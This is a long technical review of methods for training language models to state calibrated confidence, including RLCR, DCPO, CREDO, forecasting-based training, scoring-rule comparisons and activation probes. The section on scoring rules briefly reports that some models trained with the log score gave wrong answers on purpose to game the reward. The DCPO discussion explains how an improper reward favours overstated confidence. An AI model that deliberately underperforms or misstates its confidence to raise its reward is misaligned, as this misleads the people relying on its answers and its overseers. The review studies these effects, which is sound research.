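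DCPO's calibration reward penalises the absolute difference between confidence and target, not the squared difference, and absolute error is not a proper scoring rule. If the model solves a question 70% of the time, the target is 0.85 after a right attempt and 0.35 after a wrong one. A model that can't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones minimises its average error by always stating 0.85, the more frequent target, which overstates its 70% success rate. The theorem that Ma and colleagues give in support of DCPO assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, which this reward is not. The Cohere researchers used squared error in their simplified version.

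Two other groups trained RLCR alongside RLVR, in *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*. The table lists all the accuracies. "Familiar" tests cover the same subject as the training data.

| Experiment | Trained on | Familiar: RLVR | Familiar: RLCR | Unfamiliar: RLVR | Unfamiliar: RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CALIBER*, 7B | mathematics | 78.9% | 78.6% | 36.0% | 35.7% |
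| *CALIBER*, 30B | mathematics | 83.3% | 82.6% | 40.8% | 34.6% |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | mathematics | 60.4% | 56.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | programming | 51.4% | 48.2% | not tested | not tested |
| *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Qwen3-8B | mathematics | 70.6% | 68.2% | 49.5% | 50.2% |
| *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Qwen3-8B | programming | 58.1% | 55.3% | 56.4% | 51.5% |
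| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | mathematics | 56.9% | 54.8% | 47.6% | 46.0% |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 56.3% | 54.7% | 39.5% | 43.6% |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | mathematics | 66.6% | 66.0% | 47.2% | 51.0% |
| Lee and Lee, Llama-8B | mathematics | 59.5% | 52.1% | 40.5% | 42.1% |

RLCR scores below RLVR on familiar tests in all ten rows, usually by less than four points. The only exceptions are two small models in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, where RLCR was 3.4 points ahead on mathematics at 1.7 billion parameters and level with RLVR at 4 billion. RLCR will therefore most likely lose a little accuracy on the training subject, although the theorem on its optimum gives no reason to expect a loss.

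On unfamiliar tests, RLCR is more accurate than RLVR in four rows and less accurate in four. Three of the four gains come from Lee and Lee. In those three cases, both methods made the model less accurate than it was before training, but RLCR lowered accuracy by less. RLCR also lowered accuracy by less on MATH-500 in the MIT experiment.

### Other rewards and other ways to read confidence

Lee and Lee extend RLCR by asking for a second number, the model's confidence $q_r$ in its reasoning, next to its confidence $q$ in the answer. They subtract a further penalty from the RLCR reward:

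$$0.4\,(q-q_r)^2 \text{ for a correct answer, and } 0.15\,q_r^2 \text{ for a wrong one.}$$

A right answer therefore earns the highest reward when the model is as confident in its reasoning as in its answer, and a wrong answer is penalised more when the model was confident in the reasoning behind it. No grader checks the reasoning during training. The reward also favours slightly understating the chance of being right. If an answer has a 0.6 chance of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model states about 0.57.

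*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* proposes CREDO, a method that calculates confidence from the model's word probabilities. RLCR and DCPO instead have the model write a number, which it picks partly at random, like any other word. As with the repeated analyses in the MIT experiment, this variation adds to the expected squared error. The model can avoid the extra error by always writing the same number in the same situation. In practice, models go further and reuse a handful of numbers for nearly everything, so right and wrong answers often share a confidence. CREDO reserves two words of the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. The confidence is the probability of the "high" word divided by the combined probability of both. This value varies smoothly, so training can adjust it directly instead of rewarding randomly picked numbers that happen to score well.

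The next table gives averages over unfamiliar tests for all three new methods. Each of the first six rows covers several question-answering datasets, and the HotpotQA row also includes mathematics. The last row covers models trained on programming and tested on mathematics.

| New method and model | Trained on | ECE: RLVR | ECE: RLCR | ECE: new method | Brier: RLVR | Brier: RLCR | Brier: new method |
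|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALIBER, 7B | mathematics | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| CALIBER, 30B | mathematics | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| RL-ARC, Qwen2.5-7B | mathematics | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| RL-ARC, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| RL-ARC, Qwen3-8B | mathematics | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
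| RL-ARC, Llama-8B | mathematics | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| CREDO, Qwen3-8B | programming | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

RLCR cuts RLVR's calibration error by roughly half or more, as it did for the MIT group. But in five of the seven rows its Brier score is above 0.25, which is worse than a model would get by stating 0.5 confidence in every answer. RL-ARC scores clearly better than 0.25 only with Qwen3-8B.

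A control by Lee and Lee suggests that little of the improvement depends on matching confidence to individual answers. They shuffled the confidences stated by the RL-ARC version of Qwen2.5-7B across questions. On unfamiliar tests, the Brier score worsened from 0.26 to 0.27 and ECE from 0.16 to 0.19. They conclude that the gains can't come solely from a flatter spread of confidences. That is true but generous to RL-ARC, because the shuffled confidences keep nearly all of the improvement in Brier score over RLVR, which scored 0.50. They also do slightly better than RLCR's unshuffled confidences, which scored 0.28.

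Testing the two penalties separately supports the same conclusion. With only the penalty on wrong answers, which pushes confidence down, ECE on unfamiliar tests was 0.15. It was 0.21 with only the penalty on right answers, no better than RLCR. AUROC stayed between 0.53 and 0.55 in every version, so this model's confidence barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones, and training mostly just lowered it. Qwen3-8B's confidence did become better at distinguishing them, with an AUROC of 0.69 after RL-ARC and 0.66 after RLCR, compared with 0.55 after RLVR.

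The CREDO experiments raise the question of whether even that discrimination comes from calibration training. In these experiments, the RLVR model also wrote an analysis of its doubts before stating a confidence, which makes it a stronger baseline than the one in the MIT experiment. After training on programming, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 on mathematics, compared with 0.82 for RLCR. The researchers then replaced the number that each model wrote with the average of all the numbers it might have written, weighted by their probabilities. Both models now scored 0.83. The RLVR model could therefore rank its answers in an unfamiliar subject about as well as the RLCR model, but its coarse, randomly sampled numbers had hidden this. RLCR's overall level of confidence was still closer to its accuracy, with an ECE of 0.17 against 0.31.

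In the other direction, from mathematics to programming, RLCR kept a small lead in ranking (0.82 against 0.79) and in ECE (0.23 against 0.30). DCPO did not transfer as measured by ECE, which was 0.33 for its stated confidence on programming, against 0.32 for RLVR.

CREDO is also the one method here with a notable gain in accuracy, though only on mathematics, the subject used for training. Qwen3-8B reached 75.3% with CREDO, compared with 71.7% with RLVR in the same run. The gain depends on using the model's confidence to give more weight during training to attempts with surprising outcomes, such as a wrong answer given with high confidence. Without this weighting, accuracy was 72.1%. Better self-assessment can thus improve the answers if it helps determine how much each attempt counts in training. Adding the same weighting to RLCR or DCPO did not produce comparable gains, and the researchers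 describe accuracy on unfamiliar subjects as comparable across methods.

Each group finds its own method best, but the order of the others changes from one group to the next. Ma and colleagues report a slightly lower ECE for DCPO than for RLCR on mathematics (0.13 and 0.14). *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, which used the same starting model and a very similar training set, reports an ECE of 0.22 for DCPO, worse than RLCR's 0.16 and no better than RLVR's 0.20. Groups have more reason to tune their own methods carefully than their rivals', so RLCR's results here may understate what it can do. Most of the figures also come from a single training run, and results can vary considerably between runs. In the main comparisons in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, which used three runs each, RLVR's ECE on programming was 0.18, with a standard error of 0.07.

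All of these models have open weights or belong to the company that trained them, and the largest has 30 billion parameters. The tests use short-answer questions or programs that either pass or fail, and several groups use the same few datasets, mainly GPQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The training data are even narrower, since each model was trained on only one of mathematics, programming or HotpotQA.

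## Transfer between unlike kinds of task

In the experiments described so far, researchers trained a model on one subject and tested it on a few standard benchmarks. Others chose their training or test tasks to find out which kinds of task a model's confidence carries over to, and their conclusions differ sharply. One group reports that training on news forecasts improves calibration on science and trivia. Another reports that confidence learned on one family of tasks is harmful on another.

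### Confidence taught on arithmetic

Researchers studied this kind of transfer before reasoning models existed. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to state its confidence on problems that mostly involved addition and subtraction. They tested it on multiplication and division, and on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208.

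The training used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example outputs. Each of about 10,000 examples contained a question, GPT-3's own answer and the confidence it should state. That confidence was GPT-3's success rate on that type of question, so a correct answer to $10 \times 10$ could get a low number if GPT-3 usually failed at two-digit multiplication. Because the examples kept GPT-3's own answers, the training could improve only its stated confidence.

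| | Several right answers: Brier | Several right answers: calibration error | Multiply and divide: Brier | Multiply and divide: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence after training | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Probability of GPT-3's answer, no training | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Constant chosen on the training questions | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |
| Base-rate predictor | 0.245 | 0 | 0.146 | 0 |

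The last row is calculated from the constant's scores, which imply that GPT-3 was right on about 26% of the training questions, 57% of the questions with several right answers and 18% of the multiplication and division problems. On the questions with several right answers, the trained model beat even the base-rate predictor, so its confidence carried information about a new type of question. On multiplication and division, where GPT-3's accuracy was close to its accuracy on the training questions, the constant had a slightly better Brier score than the trained model and less than half its calibration error.

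To check whether GPT-3 had merely learned that long numbers are hard, Lin and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to the number of digits, the operation and the number format. This model scored 0.177 on multiplication and division, against 0.127 for GPT-3's stated confidence, but the two were almost level on the questions with several right answers (0.297 and 0.290). GPT-3's scores in this comparison differ from those in the table, and it now beats the base-rate predictor only on multiplication and division, so the evidence for transfer is less stable than the main results suggest.

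These questions are all short arithmetic problems. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty changed a lot between training and test but the content and format did not. They suggest that others try different subjects, as well as forecasting and reinforcement learning.

### Training on the news

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 questions with short answers, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. They trained Qwen3-8B on these questions and about 2,000 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and called the resulting model OpenForecaster.

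For the short-answer questions, the reward is correctness plus a score that equals the RLCR reward:

$$R = c + \bigl[c - (q-c)^2\bigr] = 2c - (q-c)^2.$$

This is RLCR with the bonus for a correct answer doubled. A model with calibrated confidence $p$ earns $p + p^2$ on average, compared with $p^2$ under RLCR. Suppose the model's best guess has a 5% chance of being right. Under RLCR, making that guess earns 0.0025 on average, and writing "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 earns 0. By the theorem, the guess is better, but the difference is so small that training may never teach the model to make it. With the extra bonus, the guess earns 0.0525 on average.

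In practice, the model trained with the RLCR reward alone answered "Unknown" with near-zero confidence in about 40% of samples. With the extra bonus, it did so in about 4% and was also more accurate. A model that stops guessing gets no practice on hard questions. Training with the correctness reward alone left the model so overconfident that it would have scored higher by stating zero confidence in every answer.

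OpenForecaster did well at forecasting, the task it was trained on. On 302 questions about events between May and August 2025, taken from news outlets not used in training, it had a better combined score for accuracy and calibration than GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model about 15 times its size. Training also made its forecasts for events up to 2028 more consistent with one another, by 44% on one measure and 19% on another.

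The important tests of transfer are SimpleQA, GPQA-Diamond (a selection of GPQA questions) and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Chandak and colleagues report better calibration than the starting model on all three, without giving the model any articles. They show the improvements in a chart and conclude that calibration from forecasting "generalizes to other domains". *Curating the Future*, their 2026 version for the machine-learning conference ICML, describes the benchmarks as unrelated to the training.

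Their discussion of this result does not compare the model with one that states a constant confidence, and that comparison could change how the result is interpreted. OpenForecaster was right on about 43% of 207 validation questions, as calculated from the published breakdown by type of question. The MIT group's model reached almost the same accuracy, 44%, on its HotpotQA training task, and a constant confidence at that level accounted for most of the improvement in ECE elsewhere. A constant of 0.43 would also have lowered the ECE of the Cohere group's 7B model after RLVR, from 0.79 to about 0.38 on SimpleQA and from 0.61 to about 0.05 on GPQA. A lower ECE on these benchmarks therefore can't show by itself that forecasting taught OpenForecaster to judge individual answers about science.

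Within forecasting, the model learned more than a general level of doubt. In a smaller experiment with 20,000 short-answer questions, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 22.4%, and the average RLCR score rose from $-0.009$ to 0.086. Since that score is accuracy minus the Brier score, the Brier score fell from 0.202 to 0.138. A predictor that always gave the model's average accuracy as its confidence would have had a Brier score of 0.156 before training and 0.174 after it, so the model went from clearly worse than this baseline to clearly better.

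### Why forecasting might transfer, and where it didn't

Forecasting has some advantages as training for confidence. A model can often become nearly certain of an algebra answer by checking its work, but it can't become certain of an election result by reasoning. Intermediate confidences are therefore often right, and the model gets a lot of practice choosing between them. The questions covered politics, sport, crime and the arts, so a cue that worked in only one subject was less useful. Training prompts also contained zero to five extracts from news articles, so the model had to judge its answers with varying amounts of evidence.

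The training questions are less varied than they look, since people's names make up about 45% of the answers and locations another 20%. SimpleQA questions also have short factual answers, so SimpleQA is closer to the training task than GPQA is. Accuracy in the larger news sections ranged only from 33% to 44%, so a model that always stated the same confidence would lose little by ignoring the subject. Chandak and colleagues don't report training the same model on as many trivia or mathematics questions with the same reward, so how much forecasting itself contributed is unknown. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) observe in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* that models can be accurate yet poorly calibrated even after fine-tuning for forecasting.

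Changing the answer format blocked much of the transfer. In the smaller experiment, Chandak and colleagues also trained a model on 20,000 yes-or-no questions from Manifold, a prediction market. Its average score on short-answer questions was only 0.004, compared with 0.086 after training on short answers. Training only on short answers did not improve performance on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Training on an equal mix of the two formats, with the same total number of questions, improved performance on both.

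Here the subject stayed roughly the same, but the meaning of the stated probability changed. On a short-answer question, the model gives the chance that its answer is right. On a yes-or-no question, it gives the chance that an event will happen, so 0.05 can express high confidence that it won't. The two training sets also came from different sources, which may explain part of the gap. Still, it would be surprising if a general sense of uncertainty carried over from news to graduate-level physics but not from one form of news question to another.

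### Five scoring rules for the same forecasts

Yes-or-no forecasting also allows a cleaner comparison of scoring rules than question answering does, because the model can't influence the event it predicts and so can't make the outcome more predictable by giving a bad answer. The log score led some question-answering models to answer wrongly on purpose, but it doesn't create that incentive in forecasting.

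In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions with five proper scoring rules, keeping all other settings the same. They tested the models on 965 further questions, 28.5% of which resolved to yes. AUROC here measures how well the forecasts separate events that happened from events that didn't.

| Training reward | Brier score | ECE | AUROC | Average output, in tokens |
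|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

All five rules in theory reward the same honest forecast, but the ECE after training with Beta(8,8) was more than twice as high as with the log score. Beta(8,8) gives most of its weight to forecasts near 0.5. Since most of these events were unlikely, it probably did little to correct the lower forecasts. The other four rules gave similar Brier scores, all well below the 0.204 of a base-rate predictor. The starting model's Brier score was also below 0.204, and AUROC rose by less than 0.03 with every rule, so training mainly adjusted the level of the forecasts.

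Turtel and colleagues show that the choice of scoring rule matters within forecasting, but they did not test which rule transfers best to other tasks, because their test questions came from the same source as their training questions. Their main comparison also used only one training run per rule, and the model that wrote the most produced about seven times as much text as the one that wrote the least. Either the single runs or the difference in length could explain some of the smaller gaps between rules.

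### Two families of tasks

*Confidence is Not Universal*, also presented at ICML in 2026, makes the strongest case against general transfer. Its abstract separates tasks that a model answers by reasoning from tasks where it retrieves or copies the answer from text. Supervised training on confidence transferred between tasks of the same kind. But training on retrieval and copying did not transfer to reasoning, and training across the two kinds made both calibration and accuracy worse. The abstract gives neither the benchmarks nor the size of these effects, so the finding is hard to weigh against the experiments with published numbers.

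For example, suppose a model answers questions about a supplied passage. It is right 90% of the time when the passage contains a matching sentence and 20% of the time when it doesn't, and it learns to give confidences of 0.9 and 0.2 in those cases. The model then gets algebra problems without a passage and solves 80% of them. If its confidence still depends on finding a matching sentence, it gives 0.2 every time. Its ECE on the algebra problems is 0.6 and its AUROC is 0.5, even though its confidence was perfectly calibrated on the training task.

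*Confidence is Not Universal* addresses this problem by separating the model's confidence in its reasoning from its confidence that it has found the right evidence. According to the abstract, this restores transfer between the families with supervised training alone. The abstract doesn't specify how the researchers combine the two parts, but one way would be to multiply the model's chance of having the right evidence by its chance of reasoning correctly from it. In the example, the algebra problem contains everything the model needs, so the first factor would be 1, and the model's doubts about the passage would no longer lower its confidence in the algebra.

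*The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* provides independent support for the idea that the source of an answer matters. It compares models weakened in different ways, such as by damaging what they remember or cutting their reasoning short, and models that answer from supplied evidence. Models with similar accuracy often had very different calibration. If a model's confidence depends on how it reached its answer, calibration learned while answering in one way may transfer poorly to another.

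### Does confidence training make models check their work?

*Confidence is Not Universal* also reports that confidence training on reasoning tasks led models to reason for longer when unsure and to check their own answers. If so, calibration training would make models more reliable in the ordinary sense that they would give more right answers. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) describe the same behaviour in more detail in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*.

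They sampled ten solutions to each of about 750 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and used the share of correct solutions as the target confidence. Training applied only to the confidence, which the model stated after its answer. No example showed the model how to check its work. Each pair of figures in the table gives the values before and after training, and the base-rate column uses accuracy after training.

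| Test and model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier after training | Brier: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3B | 68.7% → 71.3% | 0.21 → 0.06 | 0.51 → 0.81 | 0.145 | 0.204 |
| GSM8K, Qwen 1.5B | 67.9% → 69.6% | 0.19 → 0.06 | 0.50 → 0.68 | 0.229 | 0.211 |
| MATH-500, Llama 3B | 41.2% → 56.6% | 0.47 → 0.18 | 0.50 → 0.63 | 0.306 | 0.246 |
| MATH-500, Qwen 1.5B | 55.0% → 56.4% | 0.38 → 0.26 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.263 | 0.246 |
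| ARC-Challenge, Llama 3B | 65.4% → 69.5% | 0.23 → 0.06 | 0.54 → 0.73 | 0.185 | 0.212 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen 1.5B | 52.1% → 56.8% | 0.17 → 0.11 | 0.54 → 0.62 | 0.258 | 0.245 |

ARC-Challenge consists of multiple-choice science questions, so this is transfer to a new subject and a new form of answer. After training, the Llama model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones on this test, and its Brier score beats the base rate. The Qwen model's Brier score does not beat the base rate on any of the three tests. A constant confidence equal to each model's GSM8K accuracy would also have had a lower ECE than the trained model in three of the four rows for unfamiliar tests, all except Qwen on ARC-Challenge.

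On GSM8K, the trained Llama model checked its work in 20% of its solutions, up from less than 1.5%. At the lowest level of confidence, its solutions were almost five times as long as the original model's. These results don't show that doubt causes the checking, because hard questions could separately lead to long solutions and low confidence, and the model states its confidence only after it has finished reasoning.

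In a more informative control experiment, Jang and colleagues assigned the target confidences at random. Accuracy was 2.1 points lower than with the correct targets, and the extra length mostly disappeared. The correct targets therefore seem to matter for the change in reasoning, although a two-point difference on about 1,300 questions could be chance. But ECE was only 0.05 higher with random targets, so about two thirds of the improvement came from training on numbers unrelated to the questions.

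The Llama model's 15-point gain on MATH-500 is too large to be chance, but the Qwen model gained only 1.4 points on the same test. The Llama model wrote about a third more text on the test after training. The researchers did not compare it with a model that wrote as much without confidence training, so longer reasoning alone could explain the gain.

### When the last word only repeats the reasoning

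Supervised training also gave better calibration than reinforcement learning in a study of decision-making tasks, but the two methods trained different behaviours. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, January 2026) trained three Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, to choose from a fixed set of options. They trained one set of models on 500 CommonsenseQA questions and tested it on OpenBookQA, another multiple-choice collection. They trained another set to label 500 prompts safe or unsafe and tested it on a different collection of prompts.

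Their measure of confidence is the probability that the model assigns to the word or letter that gives its decision. The model doesn't state a number. These are averages over the three models and both tasks:

| | Familiar: accuracy | Familiar: ECE | Unfamiliar: accuracy | Unfamiliar: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 77.2% | 0.21 | 83.0% | 0.16 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 81.4% | 0.06 | 85.0% | 0.07 |
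| RLVR | 84.1% | 0.15 | 87.9% | 0.12 |
| RLVR with calibration loss | 83.6% | 0.10 | 89.0% | 0.07 |

RLVR's ECE on the unfamiliar sets is almost exactly its error rate, as expected for a model that is nearly certain of every answer. Yaldiz and colleagues traced this certainty to how the final word depends on the reasoning before it. When they replaced the model's reasoning on a question with reasoning from another question that led to a different decision, the model switched its decision in 92% to 100% of cases and still gave the new one a probability close to 1. The final word restates the conclusion of the reasoning, so its probability reflects how clearly the reasoning points to an option, not whether that option is right.

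This also explains why ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't correct the problem. Before training, the models assigned a probability above 0.99 to between 95% and almost 100% of their sampled decisions, so reinforcement learning had almost no doubtful samples to favour. The supervised models gave their decisions without reasoning, so the probabilities could still reflect doubt. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the training method from the effect of reasoning.

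To correct the overconfidence, Yaldiz and colleagues add a loss that applies only to the final decision. After a right answer, the target probability for the chosen option is 1. After a wrong one, the target is an equal probability for all $K$ options. This reduced overconfidence, but the target is slightly off. If the model can't tell which of its answers are wrong and has a chance $p$ of being right, the best response is to give its choice a probability of

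$$p + \frac{1-p}{K}.$$

With two options and $p = 0.8$, this is 0.9. Even perfect training would leave such a model overconfident by 0.1.

The unfamiliar tests involve the same kind of decision as the training data, so they show transfer to a new dataset, not to a new kind of task. They were also easier on average, which by itself lowers the ECE of an overconfident model. RLCR avoids the underlying problem in another way. The model writes an analysis and then a number, which can vary even when the reasoning already determines the decision.

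### Do the findings conflict?

Training with RLCR on HotpotQA, which looks like a retrieval task, improved calibration on mathematics and science. According to *Confidence is Not Universal*, calibration should not transfer in that direction. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement.

| Study | Training method | Training task | Most distant test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | supervised | addition and subtraction | other arithmetic |
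| Jang and colleagues | supervised | school mathematics | multiple-choice science |
| *Confidence is Not Universal* | supervised | either family | the other family |
| Damani and colleagues | reinforcement | HotpotQA or mathematics | science, mathematics or trivia |
| Chandak and colleagues | reinforcement | news forecasts | multiple-choice exams |
| Yaldiz and colleagues | both | multiple choice or moderation | similar datasets |

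The training data may be more varied than the label "retrieval" suggests. Two thirds of the HotpotQA questions that Damani and colleagues used for training lacked at least one key paragraph, so the model had to notice that evidence was missing and fall back on memory or inference. This gave it much more practice with both kinds of uncertainty than a dataset in which the text always contains the answer.

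The training method may also affect transfer. In supervised training, the model learns to reproduce a confidence number, usually derived from the model as it was before training. In RLCR, the model learns from the outcomes of its current answers and writes about its doubts before stating its confidence. In the MIT results, RLCR's confidence ranked answers on unfamiliar datasets better than a classifier trained by supervised learning did, which hints that the method makes a difference. But the classifier was also a separate model that wrote no analysis, so the training method was not the only difference.

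Part of the disagreement could also come from the choice of baseline. Lee and Lee's HotpotQA-trained RLCR model, for example, was more accurate on unfamiliar tests than its RLVR counterpart but less accurate than the starting model. *Confidence is Not Universal* compares with the starting model when it reports harm from training across families.

The ranking of answers is better evidence of transfer. After training on HotpotQA, RLCR had an AUROC of 0.72 on MATH-500, whereas giving every answer the same confidence would yield 0.5. This counts against the claim that confidence learned on retrieval tasks is useless for reasoning. It doesn't prove that the model learned a general skill, since the probabilities the RLVR model assigned to its mathematics answers already ranked them slightly better. RLCR's ranking was barely better than chance on GPQA.

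One experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would train copies of the same model on three datasets of equal size: mathematics, ordinary HotpotQA with every paragraph present, and HotpotQA with paragraphs removed. For each dataset, they would train one copy with supervised confidence targets and another with RLCR, using the same prompt and the same written analysis. They would then test the six models on reasoning and retrieval tasks, some with accuracy near 20% and others near 80%, to detect any model that had memorised a constant confidence level. They would repeat each training run several times and compare the results with those from the starting model and with the same confidences shuffled across questions.

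If the two families are incompatible, both methods would fail to rank mathematics answers after training on ordinary HotpotQA. If the result depends on the training method, RLCR would rank them successfully and supervised training would not. If the missing paragraphs explain the MIT result, both methods would do better on mathematics after training on the modified dataset than on the ordinary one. A seventh model, trained with RLCR on the same number of news forecasts, would test whether forecasting is better training for confidence or whether OpenForecaster's result came from more data and a different reward.

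## Whether models hold a general signal of being right

Confidence learned on mathematics would carry over to history most easily if a language model already computed, for any question, some internal quantity that tends to be higher when its answer is right. Calibration training would then only have to teach the model to report that quantity. One form of this idea is the MIT group's suggestion that RLCR works because the answer and the confidence share internal representations. Alternatively, training might work without a general signal. It might teach cues that help with one kind of task, such as whether a supplied passage contains a matching sentence, or only lower the confidence that a model states by habit.

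These explanations predict different results on an unfamiliar kind of task:

| What training taught | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| To report a general signal with the same scale everywhere | well above 0.5 | low |
| To report a general signal whose scale shifts between tasks | well above 0.5 | possibly high |
| Cues that work only on the training task | near 0.5, or lower if a cue misleads | unpredictable |
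| A lower habitual confidence | no better than before training | low only where accuracy is near the habitual level |

Researchers look for such signals with probes. A probe is a small classifier that they train to read a quantity, here the chance of being correct, from a model's internal activations. A linear probe combines the activations $h$ using learned weights $w$ and a constant $b$, then converts the result to a probability:

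$$q = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A probe can be poorly calibrated on a new task and still detect a general signal of being right, as long as it still tends to rank right answers above wrong ones. Suppose a probe assigns Model B's answers confidences of 0.9 and 0.3. On a new subject, a shift in the activations unrelated to correctness adds 3 to $w^\top h + b$ for every answer, which raises the confidences to 0.99 and 0.90. If 90% of the first group and 30% of the second are still correct, the ECE rises from 0 to about 0.35, but the AUROC stays at 0.81 because the order of the answers hasn't changed.

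### Calibration before reasoning training

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) reported that larger models were better at predicting whether their own answers were correct. In one method, the researchers asked a model whether its own proposed answer was true and used the probability of the word "True" as its confidence. They also trained models to predict from the question alone whether their answers would be correct. These predictions transferred partly to new tasks but were poorly calibrated there.

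*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) suggests where such an ability could come from. It studied base models, which have been trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions or reason. The researchers sampled several answers to each question and used another model to group the ones with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. They took the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence, rather than asking the model to state a number. A model is semantically calibrated if this share matches how often the most common answer is right. For example, on questions where the share is 70%, that answer should be right 70% of the time.

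Ordinary text prediction could produce this kind of calibration without anyone aiming for it. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.7 and the only other answer 0.3, but on questions of this sort the answer it rates more likely is right 60% of the time. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct text, which averages 0.696 here if we ignore the wording of the answers. Lowering the 0.7 to 0.6 would reduce the loss to 0.673. A simple correction would therefore always improve a semantically miscalibrated model's predictions, and training should find it if it is easy to learn.

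The correction is easy only if the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to end up giving each answer. This is plausible for a one-word reply but much less so when the answer depends on a page of working. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. Base models were reliably calibrated when they replied in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step. Models with instruction training were not reliably calibrated in any of these formats.

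The researchers prove that a model is calibrated if and only if there is no such correction left to make. They only partly prove the other steps of the argument, and they assume that questions like those in each test made up a reasonable share of the training text. The theory therefore doesn't predict calibration on questions unlike anything in that text.

For short factual answers, calibration training may restore a lost ability, since instruction training damages a calibration that base models had. For step-by-step reasoning, it would probably have to create a new one, because the base models were not reliably calibrated in that setting. Even for short answers, the base model's calibration shows in how its answers vary across repeated samples, and stating it as a number is a separate skill. The base model in the MIT experiment stated confidences that barely distinguished right answers from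 wrong ones on HotpotQA. At best, RLCR teaches a model to state an uncertainty that was previously visible only through repeated sampling.

### Probes against stated confidence

Sarfati and colleagues compared probes with stated confidence in three models that forecast news events, using the questions OpenForecaster was trained on. One model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, is a version of Qwen3-8B trained for forecasting with reinforcement learning. The other two, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, are general models that the researchers left unchanged. The team also tried probes on mathematics, using Qwen3-8B before and after training with DCPO, which rewards the answer and the confidence separately.

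| Model and test | AUROC: probe | AUROC: alternative | ECE: probe | ECE: alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, news | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, news | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, news | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.894 | 0.752 | 0.083 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3-8B after DCPO, mathematics | 0.929 | 0.865 | 0.143 | 0.125 |

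For news, the alternative is the model's stated confidence. For mathematics, it is the best measure that doesn't use a probe, chosen separately for AUROC and ECE.

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that overconfidence comes more from how models report their confidence than from a lack of self-knowledge. The result for Eternis-Forecaster gives this only weak support, because the model's stated confidence ranked the forecasts just as well as the probe did. The probe's confidence levels were more accurate, but it had learned them from thousands of forecasts with known outcomes. When the model stated a confidence of 0.93, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 0.75, it was right 44% of the time. Replacing those values with 0.70 and 0.44 would remove much of the error without reading any activations.

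GLM-4.5-Air is a better example of a model having information that its stated confidence leaves out. Its reasoning sometimes contained a draft probability, which could have helped the probe. After the researchers removed those cases, the probe's AUROC was still 0.11 higher than that of the stated confidence (95% interval 0.07 to 0.15). For GLM-4.7-Flash, the corresponding interval included zero.

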